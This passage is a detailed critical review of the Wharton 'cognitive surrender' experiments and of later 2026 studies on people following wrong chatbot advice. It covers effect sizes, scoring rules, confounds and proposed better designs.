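People chose how much to use the chatbot, so a comparison between AI-Users and Independents may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. The 60-point gap doesn't have this problem because it compares AI-Users with themselves, on trials where the chatbot's answers were randomly set to be accurate or faulty.

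According to the heading of Study 2, System 3 "buffers" the effects of time pressure. It does in the sense that AI-Users with a correct chatbot and 30 seconds got 71.3% right, far more than people working alone with unlimited time. But in the pooled data, the time limit lowered scores by 13.5 points both when people had no AI and when they had accurate AI, so accurate AI raised scores without reducing the effect of the limit. AI-Users did lose less to the limit than Independents, 8 or 9 points compared with 17.5, but this was true whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

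### Study 3: payment and feedback

In Study 3, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. They gave some of the 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer, along with an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them immediately after each answer whether it was right. The others got neither the bonus nor the feedback. As in Study 2, each person had one question without the chatbot.

The method section lists 238 people in the group with payment and feedback and 212 in the other. These numbers appear to be swapped, because the paper's averages and standard errors are consistent only if 212 people had payment and feedback.

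| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct on accurate trials | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct on faulty trials | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right answers overridden, after asking | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Wrong answers overridden, after asking | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Without payment or feedback, people overrode wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. With payment and feedback, they overrode more than twice as many wrong answers and somewhat fewer right ones. They had become better at telling the two apart, which is preferable to becoming more suspicious of the chatbot in general. By contrast, the forcing functions that Buçinca's team tested in 2021 reduced people's use of good advice as well as bad.

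People with payment and feedback still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they got when they consulted the AI. Among AI-Users, accuracy rose from 26.8% to 40.6% on faulty trials and from 77.2% to 84.8% on accurate trials. The gap between the two kinds of trial narrowed only from about 50 points to about 44.

The improvement looks even smaller when compared with the unaided scores. People given payment and feedback got 64.2% right on the question without the chatbot but only 45.5% on faulty trials, a drop of almost 19 points. The other group's score dropped by about 12 points. Wrong advice lowered scores more in the first group because its members would have solved more of the puzzles themselves. Averaged over right and wrong advice, they scored 63.3% with the chatbot, almost the same as alone, while the less motivated group scored about seven points higher with it than without it. These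 differences are rough because each person answered only one question unaided, but a chatbot that was wrong half the time seems not to have helped, on average, people who were trying hard.

Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback only in combination, so Study 3 can't show which mattered more. Feedback may have shown people that the chatbot made mistakes, that the puzzles were trickier than they looked, or both. Unaided scores rose by about 22 points, which suggests that much of the benefit had nothing to do with AI. Outside an experiment, people rarely learn within seconds whether each answer was right, so an employer who copied only the bonus might see much less improvement.

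Overrides of wrong answers more than doubled within a session of seven questions, and the 42.3% average includes the first question, which participants answered before receiving any feedback. Teddy Downey was therefore too gloomy when he told Shaw and Nave on the Capitol Forum call that their paper made surrender look inevitable, since they had tried to find a way around it and couldn't.

Study 3 also provides better evidence on confidence than Study 1, because participants rated each answer separately, before learning whether it was right. Their average confidence was 82.2 on questions with the chatbot and 77.5 on the question without it, a smaller difference than in Study 1. They were about equally confident on accurate and faulty trials, even though they got half as many right on the faulty ones. This fits Nave's remark about being confidently wrong much better than the single rating in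 Study 1 does. Even so, each additional 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right.

### The pooled effect

Shaw and Nave combined the data from all three experiments, as they had planned in advance, including data from another 81 people who took Study 1 online. They report 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, although the group sizes they give add up to 1,375. The main result is an odds ratio of 16.07 between accurate and faulty trials.

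The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one situation divided by the odds in another. In Study 1, people got 71.0% right on accurate trials, so the odds of a correct answer were 71.0 ÷ 29.0, or 2.45. On faulty trials they got 31.5% right, so the odds were 31.5 ÷ 68.5, or 0.46. Dividing 2.45 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of about 5.3.

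Shaw and Nave report an odds ratio of about 14 for the same comparison. Their statistical model estimates how much the odds change for a given person on a given puzzle. The raw percentages give only 5.3 because they average over strong and weak reasoners and over easy and hard puzzles, which makes the ratio smaller. The pooled ratio of 16.07 (95% confidence interval 11.50 to 22.46) comes from the same kind of model.

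In Study 1, people were a little over twice as likely to be right when the AI was accurate as when it was faulty. Shaw and Nave write that correct responding was "over 16 times greater" with accurate AI, which can mislead readers because 16 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities.

They also report Cohen's *h*, a measure of the gap between two proportions that can be worked out directly from the percentages:

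*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

With *p*₁ = 0.710 and *p*₂ = 0.315, *h* is 0.81. Psychologists conventionally call values above 0.8 large. The three experiments in the pooled analysis gave similar values, between 0.78 and 0.86, so the result does not depend on one unusual sample.

The gap remained large in every condition, with an odds ratio of 15.50 under ordinary conditions, 14.28 with the time limit, and 11.05 with payment and feedback. Shaw and Nave compare these figures with the odds ratios for the time limit itself (0.42) and for payment and feedback (3.45), and conclude that the chatbot mattered much more than either.

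The comparison is a little unfair because the chatbot's odds ratio compares wrong advice with right advice, which adds the harm of one to the benefit of the other, while the time limit's compares having a limit with having none. A fairer odds ratio for the chatbot compares wrong advice with no advice. In Study 1 it was 0.37, close to the time limit's 0.42. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points in Study 1, and a 30-second limit lowered unaided accuracy in Study 2, also by 14.3 points.

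Shaw and Nave also describe a dose–response relationship: the more questions people used the chatbot on, the more their scores depended on whether it was right. Some of this is inevitable, since the chatbot's answers can't affect people who never consult it. Participants also chose how much to use it, whereas researchers assign the dose in a drug trial.

### Who followed the chatbot

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of following it. For each trait, the table gives the Study 1 odds ratio for a score one standard deviation higher. A value above 1 means that people who scored higher on the trait were more likely to show the behavior.

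| | Opening the chat | Following a wrong answer, after asking | Being right on a faulty trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 0.36 |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 0.74 (not significant) | 1.86 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (not significant) | 0.23 | 1.96 |

People who scored high on need for cognition or fluid intelligence did better on faulty trials, apparently for different reasons. Those high in need for cognition, who enjoy thinking, asked the chatbot less often, but Study 1 doesn't clearly show that they were better at rejecting its errors once they had asked. Those with higher fluid intelligence were much better at rejecting errors, perhaps because checking the puzzles took them less effort.

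People with a strong need for closure didn't ask the chatbot more often than others did, but when they asked, they were more likely to give its answer. This fits the idea that chatbots appeal to people partly because an answer settles the question.

Study 2 confirmed the result for trust but not the others. Once people had opened the chat, neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence predicted whether they followed it. Shaw and Nave report that AI-Users scored lower than Independents on need for cognition (3.36 versus 3.57) and that the difference was highly significant. But their test has more than 2,400 degrees of freedom, and the experiment had 485 people. They seem to have counted each trial as a separate person, which would make a small difference look far more certain than it is. When they related need for cognition to chatbot use in another way, the link was not significant. The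 difference in trust was much larger (4.44 versus 3.45) and was significant by both methods.

In the pooled data, the gap between accurate and faulty trials was wider for people who trusted AI more and narrower for those with higher need for cognition or fluid intelligence. Need for cognition had the weakest effect of the three, with an odds ratio of 0.83 and a confidence interval that reached 0.98, where 1 means no effect. Wharton Executive Education tells managers that people who enjoy thinking problems through are "better protected". That is true of the pooled results, but a manager would learn more from asking staff how much they trust AI.

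The finding about trust is harder to interpret because participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, when they had already spent several minutes using or avoiding the chatbot. Someone who had just copied five answers might report more trust to make sense of having done so. In Study 3, participants who received feedback had also just learned how often the chatbot's answers were wrong. Measuring trust a week beforehand would show whether it predicts who follows wrong advice.

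### One task, one session, one setting

Shaw and Nave acknowledge that their results may not apply outside controlled experiments. In everyday life, people use AI among colleagues, with their own goals, and often with something at stake. Shaw described the experiments to PsyPost as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI. He said the next step was to study surrender in medicine, law and education.

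The researchers note that the experiments used only one kind of task, and suggest testing probabilistic reasoning, everyday decisions and moral judgment. People might be quicker to question a wrong AI answer on other tasks, where it need not match their first hunch.

Each person used the chatbot in one short session, so the experiments can't show whether trust grows or fades with experience. Shaw and Nave ask how people might learn to spot an AI's mistakes over time. They also suggest that having to answer to someone else could reduce surrender, as it had reduced errors among Skitka's students, but they did not test this.

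The chatbot's error rate was also artificial. The researchers dictated its answers to the puzzles, so the model's age hardly matters, but no one would keep using an assistant that got half of all simple sums wrong. People using a more reliable assistant would get much less practice at catching errors, so the feedback that helped in Study 3 might take months to have the same effect.

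## What the Wharton measure can and cannot separate

Shaw and Nave counted how often people followed the chatbot, and also used people's answers to sort trials into cognitive surrender and cognitive offloading. This sorting is the most direct evidence that the two differ. However, it is based only on what people typed, which shows who repeated the chatbot's wrong answers but not who had thought about them.

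### The scoring rule

Shaw and Nave apply the rule to trials on which a person consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer. They count the trial as surrender if the person then gave that answer, offloading if the person gave the right answer, and a failed override if the person gave a different wrong answer. For example, when the chatbot says that the ball costs 10 cents, typing 10 is surrender, typing 5 (the right answer) is offloading, and typing 20 is a failed override.

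| Trials where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong | All experiments | Payment and feedback | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the chatbot's answer (surrender) | 73.2% | 57.9% | Not stated |
| Gave the right answer (offloading) | 19.7% | 37.1% | 6.2% |
| Gave another wrong answer (failed override) | 7.1% | About 5% | 13.8% |

Payment and feedback raised the offloading share by about 19 points. The time limit lowered it by about 12 points and raised the share of failed overrides by about 8.

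If the three shares have to add up to 100%, surrender under the time limit was 80.0%, but people in Study 2 followed wrong answers only 72.3% of the time under that limit. The 7.7-point difference may come from trials on which people asked the chatbot and then ran out of time, since someone who gives no answer has neither followed the chatbot nor overridden it.

The rule can also easily mislead when people are under a time limit. A 30-second limit did not make people follow wrong answers more often, but fewer of those who did not follow them managed to solve the puzzle. Shaw and Nave estimate that the odds of surrender relative to offloading roughly tripled as a result. This could mean that hurried people check less, but it could equally mean that they doubted the chatbot as often as before and had no time to find the right answer.

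### Thinking inferred from answers

Surrender means not evaluating an answer, but the number a participant types doesn't show whether they evaluated it. In the bat-and-ball problem, someone who checked that a dollar and 10 cents make $1.10 but forgot to check the difference in price would count as having surrendered, just like someone who read only the answer.

Research on the Cognitive Reflection Test gives some idea of how many people are like Bill. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, had people think aloud while they answered riddles that need no arithmetic. In one riddle, you are running a race and pass the person in second place, and you have to say what place you are now in. The tempting answer is first, but the right answer is second. Raters listened to 47 people and noted, before learning each final answer, whether the person had reconsidered their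 first response or given a reason for any response.

Byrd and colleagues found that 28.5% of the tempting wrong answers involved some reflection and 19.8% of the right answers involved none. They conclude that the final answer usually, but not always, shows whether someone reflected, which seems fair. In earlier research they cite on the arithmetic puzzles, which are closer to the Wharton ones, 39% of the tempting answers came from people who had reflected on their first response.

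Participants in those studies had no chatbot. If people who followed the Wharton chatbot reflected as often as those participants did, between 21 and 29 of the 73.2 percentage points would represent people who thought about the answer and still got it wrong. The true number could be lower, because a finished answer on the screen gives people less reason to think, or higher, because the chatbot's explanation gives them something to examine. Some of the reflection was also very slight. One example from Byrd's team is "I want to say 1st but, umm, yeah, 1st." That might still be surrender if the term means accepting an answer with minimal scrutiny, but not if it means accepting one with no scrutiny.

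The rule also can't separate willingness to check from ability to solve the puzzle, because only a right answer counts as offloading. Shaw and Nave report that people with higher fluid intelligence had lower odds of surrendering rather than offloading (an odds ratio of 0.37 for a score one standard deviation higher). Part of that difference is inevitable, because someone who distrusts the chatbot but can't do the algebra can't be scored as offloading. People with more trust in AI had higher odds of surrendering (an odds ratio of 4.36), which is harder to explain by differences in ability.

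"Offloading" is an odd name for these trials. Shaw and Nave describe offloading as getting help from a tool and working it into one's own reasoning. Carol, who rejected the chatbot's answer of 10 cents and worked out the answer herself, got no help from it. Others in her category may have known the answer immediately, or may have solved the puzzle before asking and only wanted confirmation.

Dan set up the equation himself and asked the chatbot only to solve it. This is offloading as Shaw and Nave define it, but they would count his trial as surrender because he typed the chatbot's wrong result. Offloading can therefore appear in these figures only when it fails, and it is then counted as surrender. "Successful override" would be a more accurate name for the 19.7%.

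### The trials with right answers

Shaw and Nave don't classify trials on which the chatbot was right, which make up about half of those on which people consulted it. When the chatbot correctly says 5 cents, someone who copies the answer without checking it and someone who checks it carefully both type 5. By definition, only the first has surrendered, but the two look the same in the data.

The accurate trials would be worth classifying, because the right answer usually contradicts people's first hunch. Someone who thinks the answer is 10 cents, sees the chatbot give 5 and types 5 has let the chatbot change their answer. On a faulty trial, the chatbot gives the same answer as the hunch, so it may have changed nothing. The accurate trials are therefore clearer evidence that the chatbot influences people. In Study 1, participants who consulted the chatbot followed it on 92.7% of accurate trials.

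Switching to the chatbot's correct answer is poor evidence of surrender. The chatbot gave a short explanation with each answer, and anyone who read that a 5-cent ball and a 105-cent bat add up to 110 cents could quickly confirm it. Changing an answer after checking it this way is good thinking.

The follow rates set an upper limit on how often people copied answers without reading them, but no lower limit. People who copy whatever appears will copy right and wrong answers alike. In Study 1, people followed 79.8% of the wrong answers they received, so if unread copying was equally common on right-answer and wrong-answer trials, it happened on at most 79.8% of each kind.

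### The same count as a commission error

The 73.2% is also a commission-error rate, and a researcher who studied cockpits would probably have reported it as one. Researchers who study AI advice call the same behaviour overreliance, which Vasconcelos and colleagues define as agreeing with an AI when it is incorrect. The rule could not separate surrender from automation bias, however well it separated surrender from offloading.

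Shaw and Nave's theory predicts signs of surrender other than errors. Of these, the main text reports results only on overrides and confidence, not on checking or the length of justifications. The methods section mentions response times, but the main text gives no results for them. The main text also doesn't analyse what people typed into the chat window, which might show whether they pasted in the whole puzzle or asked about one step.

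Shaw and Nave intended Study 3 to help separate surrender from ordinary deference. They reasoned that people may defer to AI by a rule of thumb, because they think it is accurate. Feedback showing the chatbot's errors should weaken that kind of deference.

People followed the chatbot's wrong answers less often when they had payment and feedback, but they still followed more than half of them. The remaining reliance could be surrender, or it could come from a rule of thumb for trusting the chatbot that people had only begun to adjust. They had little chance to learn in one session. Each person had six questions with the chatbot available, and it was wrong on about three of them, so someone who consulted it half the time would have seen one or two of its errors. The payment may also have changed people's behaviour.

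### What people would have typed anyway

The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give without help. In 2023 Meyer and Frederick published 59 studies of the bat-and-ball problem with more than 73,000 participants. According to *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, a researcher's summary of that work, people were strongly drawn to the wrong answer, 10 cents, both online and on paper. A participant who typed 10 after the chatbot gave that answer may have been about to type it anyway.

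The results of Study 1 give an estimate of how often this happened. In about 42 of every 100 faulty trials, the participant consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer. If all 42 answers would otherwise have been right, accuracy would have been 42 points lower than in the group without AI, but it was only 14.3 points lower.

14.3 ÷ 42.1 ≈ 0.34

In about a third of the cases where people took a wrong answer from the chatbot, they would therefore have answered correctly without it. In the other two-thirds, or about 28 of every 100 faulty trials, they would have been wrong anyway.

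This estimate assumes that the group without AI shows how the others would have done alone, which is reasonable because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. It also assumes that the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, and that its wrong answers never helped anyone. If a confident "10 cents" made some people suspicious enough to work out the right price, then wrong advice made the others miss more than 14 answers they would have got right, and the share would be above a third. The estimate also doesn't show that everyone who would have been wrong anyway would have typed the same number, though people who miss these puzzles generally give the tempting answer.

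The two-thirds can't support the claim that System 3 displaces System 2, though these people may still have surrendered. Earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that people can scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. A chatbot that repeats someone's first hunch may therefore make them especially unlikely to check it.

The harm from wrong advice looks larger when measured against only the puzzles that people could have solved alone. People asked for help on about 53 of every 100 faulty trials. If they were as good at the puzzles as the group without AI, they would have solved about 24 of those 53 alone. Wrong advice made them miss about 14 of the 24, or roughly six in ten. People who ask for help are probably a little worse than average at these puzzles, or ask about the harder ones. In that case, they would have solved fewer than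 24 alone, and wrong advice made them miss a larger share of those.

In most trials scored as surrender, surrendering probably did not change whether the person got the answer right. But people who could have solved a puzzle alone usually failed it after the chatbot misled them. A headline figure of 73% or 80% does not show either of these effects.

### When copying pays

Following an AI's advice is usually rational. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, point out that this makes it hard to tell whether people who think less for themselves are worse off or are dividing the work efficiently. They dealt with this by asking questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. The Wharton chatbot was right about half the time, which was enough to help the average participant.

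If people had kept using the chatbot as they did in Study 1, it would have had to get about 64% of the questions wrong before access to it lowered the average score below the 45.8% that people got alone.

Someone who copied every answer from the chatbot without reading the question would have beaten the 45.8% average for people working alone as long as the chatbot was wrong less than about 54% of the time. In the experiment it was wrong 50% of the time, so the average participant would have scored slightly higher by copying everything than by working alone. Participants didn't know the error rate, but they probably expected ChatGPT to do much better than that on simple sums, which would have made copying look even more attractive. Only the participants in Study 3 who received payment and feedback could earn a bonus by being right.

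The break-even point depends on how well people would do alone. In Study 3, the same calculation puts it at about 69% wrong answers for people without payment or feedback, and about 47% for people with both, who did much better unaided. These rough figures suggest that the same chatbot could be worth copying for someone who wasn't trying very hard but not for someone who was.

Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational, so none of this shows that surrender didn't happen. But it does mean that reading 73.2% as a failure rate is a mistake.

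The results on confidence count against this generous reading. Someone who sensibly hands work to an assistant should have some idea of how well the assistant is doing. In Study 1, the number of faulty trials varied by chance between people, and each extra one should have lowered their score on the seven puzzles by about 5.6 percentage points (a seventh of the 39.5-point gap between accurate and faulty trials). Confidence fell by an estimated 1.1 points on a 100-point scale with each extra faulty trial, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change. The steepest fall within the 95% confidence interval was 2.9 points, about half the expected fall in accuracy.

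People evidently didn't notice most of the errors. This fits poorly with offloading in the narrow sense, because someone supervising the chatbot should have noticed more of them. It fits well with surrender, and also with a person who trusted ChatGPT for good reasons and never looked closely, but that person couldn't have found out when ChatGPT no longer deserved that trust.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which people discussed five questions with an AI. Without feedback, an AI that had argued for the wrong answer on the first four questions persuaded 89% of people on the fifth, and one that had been right all along persuaded 90%. With feedback, the figures were 61% and 95%. Deferring to a source regardless of its record is hard to call rational, although the people without feedback had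 no direct way of learning the AI's record.

### What a better test would record

Most of these problems come from not knowing what a person would have answered without the advice. Researchers who study advice-taking usually find this out with a judge-advisor design, in which a person gives an answer, sees the advice and may then revise. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of the studies used this kind of procedure. One reason is that researchers can't tell from final answers alone whether people distinguished good advice from bad or just happened to agree with it.

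Researchers can also use people's first answers to set a standard for how much people should rely on the AI. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's decisions with the best anyone could do by combining those people's own predictions with the AI's. This comparison requires knowing what people predicted before they saw the AI's recommendation.

The table applies one common set of labels, from *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), to the bat-and-ball problem, where the right answer is 5.

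| First answer | Chatbot's answer | Final answer | Wharton label | Label when the first answer is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | Surrender | Over-reliance |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Surrender | None |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | Offloading | Correct self-reliance |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | None | Correct AI reliance |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | None | Incorrect self-reliance |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | None | None |

When a person's first answer matches the advice, researchers can't infer whether they relied on it. For example, someone might think of 10 cents, see 10 cents in the advice and type 10. Based on the estimate from Study 1, such cases may make up most of the trials that Shaw and Nave score as surrender. Raees and Papangelis describe a more traditional approach that counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand, and the Wharton rule counts the same cases as surrender.

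Asking people for a first answer makes them think, and Buçinca's team used it to reduce over-reliance. An experiment that always asked for one would therefore probably find less surrender than there is in everyday life. Jones and colleagues collected the first answers well before the advice. Their participants answered 30 questions and rated their confidence in each before discussing five of them with the AI.

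They also allowed for people who change their minds at random. If *c* is a person's confidence in their first answer, from 0 to 1, they expected the person to switch between two possible answers by chance (1 − *c*) ÷ 2 of the time. Someone who is 20% confident would switch 40% of the time without being persuaded. An experimenter still worried about the effect of asking could ask a random half of the participants and see whether the others followed the chatbot more.

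More simply, Shaw and Nave could count how often the 121 people without AI in Study 1 gave each tempting answer to the same seven puzzles. They already have these typed answers, but the main text reports only how many people got right. The count would show how many more of the tempting answers the chatbot produced. In a new experiment, the chatbot could instead give wrong answers that look reasonable but rarely come to mind unaided. Anyone who typed one of those would almost certainly have taken it from the chatbot.

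A first answer still wouldn't show whether someone checked the advice. Recording how long they took would help a little. Stupple et al. (2017) timed 391 people on the original three-question test and found only a weak correlation between how long they took and whether they were right. On two of the three questions, correct and tempting answers did not show the expected difference in time. Timing the gap between the chatbot's reply and the person's answer would be more useful. Someone who types "10" two seconds after a long reply appears can't have read all of it, but a minute's wait doesn't show that they did, because they may have been distracted.

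Researchers could also observe the checking directly. They could hide the puzzle while the chat window is open, so that people have to click to see the prices again, and provide an on-screen calculator that records its use. Or they could ask people to think aloud as they read the chatbot's reply. Byrd and colleagues detected no effect of thinking aloud on performance, and their second study recorded 102 people online, so the method doesn't require a laboratory. It does require patient raters, and Byrd's agreed only moderately about what counted as reflection.

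Written reasons are easier to collect. Jones and colleagues asked for one with every revised answer, and asking for them in a Wharton-style experiment would test the prediction that people who surrender give shorter justifications. But people can make up a reason afterwards, as some of Mosier's pilots remembered warning signs that had never appeared, so a written reason is better evidence when it agrees with a record of what the person did.

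To learn whether surrender gradually weakens people's own reasoning, researchers would also have to test the same people repeatedly, sometimes without the AI. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* proposes this, but its authors have so far tried the idea only in a computer simulation.

These records could separate surrender from automation bias even in a single session. They could show that the version of Bill who got $1.20 and still deferred to the chatbot had checked its answer, and that someone who typed a correct 5 two seconds after the reply appeared had not. Under the Wharton rule, only the first person counts as having surrendered.

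## Later experiments on people and wrong AI advice

No independent team appears to have repeated the Wharton experiments exactly, with the same puzzles and an optional chat window. In 2026 several teams changed part of the design, for example by letting people decline to answer or by logging whether they checked what the AI told them. Their results fill some of the gaps in the Wharton data.

### Film questions that the AI got wrong

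Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Participants typed their answers and could always say that they didn't know, a response that Shaw and Nave had not measured.

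In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions on average, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. The AI tool had failed to reply to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the study with recorded replies. In the repeat, Study 1b, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

Studies 2 to 4 also tested the effect of paying people. Those in the paid groups earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither earned nor lost money if they declined to answer. In Studies 2 and 3, people chose whether to ask the AI. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question, much as AI summaries now appear above search results.

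| | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, Study 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Declined, Study 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Declined, Study 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Right, Study 2 | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Right, Study 3 | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Right, Study 4 | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the three studies, unpaid people gave right answers 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. The AI reduced their right answers by about two-thirds, though some of the lost answers would have been guesses. When the researchers asked what vehicle a character drives, for example, they accepted "a car" as correct. The real car is a Toyota and Step 3.5 Flash's answer was a Fiat 500, so people could score a point with a vague guess but not by copying the AI.

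Study 2 also measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Unpaid people without AI averaged 29.6, close to the 28% they got right. Those with AI averaged 75.9 and got 10% right. In the paid groups, average confidence was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. According to the paper's abstract, confidence "nearly doubled", which is true of the paid groups, but in the unpaid groups it was about two and a half times as high with AI. More people without AI declined to answer, and they presumably gave low ratings, but this can't explain much of the gap. Only 17% of answers in the unpaid group without AI were refusals, and even if all of those were rated zero, the remaining answers would have averaged only about 36.

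Money made people a little more careful. Paid people consulted the AI on fewer of the six questions than unpaid people did, 4.9 compared with 5.4 in Study 2 and 4.5 compared with 5.3 in Study 3. In all three studies, paid people with AI gave more right answers than unpaid people with AI. In Studies 3 and 4, money made no difference to the accuracy of people without AI, though one sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round. Money did not clearly affect how often people declined in Study 2. In Study 3, which showed a reminder of the payments beside every question, money raised the rate of declining among people with AI from 2% to 8%. The researchers had predicted that money would affect declining less among people with AI, but none of the three studies supported this.

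In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people followed it at least as readily as when they had to ask for it. This partly answers the defenders of System 0, who had objected that the Wharton participants had to open a chat window to get any advice. Only 7% of the unpaid answers were right with automatic advice, compared with 11% when people had to ask, although these figures come from separate studies.

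### Was it a mistake to follow?

Copying the Wharton chatbot slightly raised the average score, which is a reason to defend doing it. That reason doesn't apply to Step 3.5 Flash, because following it lowered people's scores and cost the paid groups money.

When a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above one-half. In Study 3, paid participants without AI on average got 27% of the six questions right and 32% wrong, declined to answer 41%, and lost about 3 cents in total. Those with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost about 36 cents.

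Their decisions may still have been reasonable given what they knew. Nobody told them the AI was unreliable, and they received no feedback. If their confidence ratings are taken as probabilities, the paid participants with AI in Study 2 thought they had about a 74% chance of being right, which is high enough to justify answering. On this reading, their mistake was expecting too much of the AI.

Participants used to one of the leading chatbots could also reasonably expect a right answer, since they never saw the name of the model they were using. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the question about the vehicle but were often right on the others.

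The fall in "I don't know" answers is also less worrying than it first looks. Someone who has never seen *Momo* says they don't know the turtle's colour because they have no information about it. After looking it up, they have some, so it would be odd to keep saying they don't know. People who consulted a printed film guide would presumably also stop answering "I don't know". A comparison group given wrong answers in such a guide would show how much of the fall is specific to AI.

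People also couldn't check these answers on the spot, as they can with the price of the ball. Someone who hadn't seen the film could only compare the AI's answer with a guess. The loss of right answers is better evidence of surrender, because at least some of it must have come from people who remembered the film but typed the AI's answer anyway, or who asked the AI before trying to remember.

The effect of money also counts against the most generous reading, because people who fully trusted the AI would have had no reason to consult it less when they stood to lose by being wrong. When they were unpaid, people probably followed it casually some of the time. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a general warning made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a classification task, but Marcoccia's participants had no such warning.

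Marcoccia and colleagues use all three terms. They list the Wharton paper among research on cognitive offloading, compare the effect of money with the effect of accountability on automation bias, and suggest that teaching people how AI fails might protect them from cognitive surrender. Their accuracy results fit automation bias best, because accepting a wrong answer from the AI is a commission error. Asking the AI about most questions is offloading in the broad sense. The rate at which people declined to answer comes closest to surrender, because a person who stops saying "I don't know" may have let the AI decide whether they know enough to answer. But that rate does not show whether people evaluated the AI's answer first, and the researchers did not record whether anyone checked it elsewhere.

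### Advisers with a track record

Jones and colleagues told participants at the start that their adviser might not always be correct, and gave them a chance to discover that it was unreliable. Not knowing that the advice could be wrong is therefore a weaker explanation for following it than it was for the film questions.

The 30 questions covered physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One was whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size is smoother. Participants answered all the questions alone, then took advice on five of them, one after another. The advisers argued for the answers the researchers assigned them, and across the four experiments they were right on all, half or none of the first four of those five questions.

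Experiment 3 was the hardest test for the adviser. Its 420 students took advice on a fifth question, which they had originally answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. The adviser always argued that they were wrong. Some students discussed each question with GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes, while others saw only a one-line message giving the AI's answer. The researchers estimated that only about 3% would have switched answers by chance.

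| Students who switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question | Adviser right on the first four | Adviser wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who learned the right answer after each conversation came to rely much more on the helpful adviser than on the unhelpful one. Those who got no feedback did not, and they seem to have treated the two alike. They switched answers slightly more often for the adviser that had always been wrong (48%, compared with 38% for the helpful one), but the difference was not statistically significant.

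Shaw and Nave had tested feedback and payment only together, and these later experiments help separate their effects. Jones's team gave feedback without paying for right answers, so feedback alone made people more selective. Marcoccia's team offered payment without feedback and found a modest improvement. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but feedback seems to have the larger effect.

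Even so, feedback did not fully protect people who were unsure of themselves. Participants with the always-wrong adviser in Experiment 1 rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them switched to its answer on the fifth question, about which they had little confidence. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance on such questions, so the adviser's influence accounts for only part of the 61%.

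People's trust in the AI did not grow much with experience either. They tended to rely on it heavily from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when feedback exposed its errors. The researchers had expected the opposite. The result also differs from Shaw's account of a person who gradually comes to trust an AI because it does well at coding, but he was describing much longer use than five conversations.

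There is also evidence that people evaluated what the adviser told them. Among students in Experiment 3 who got no feedback, 81% of those who disagreed with the AI on the first four questions adopted its answer when it was right, but only 48% did when it was wrong. People who accepted every answer without evaluating it would not show this gap. With one-line messages the gap disappeared (25% when the AI was right and 32% when it was wrong), so people seem to have needed the discussion to tell good advice from bad. Oddly, resisting a wrong adviser on the early questions did not make students trust it less on the fifth.

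This is a cleaner measure of automation bias than the Wharton count because the researchers knew each person's first answer and could exclude people who already agreed with the wrong advice. It is a poor measure of surrender because participants had already thought about the question, and they asked probing questions in about half of all the conversations. Someone who argues with the AI and then gives in is like the version of Bill who worked out that the prices came to $1.20 and still deferred to the chatbot. The results don't measure offloading either, since everyone had to answer alone and then receive the advice.

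### AI advisers and human advisers

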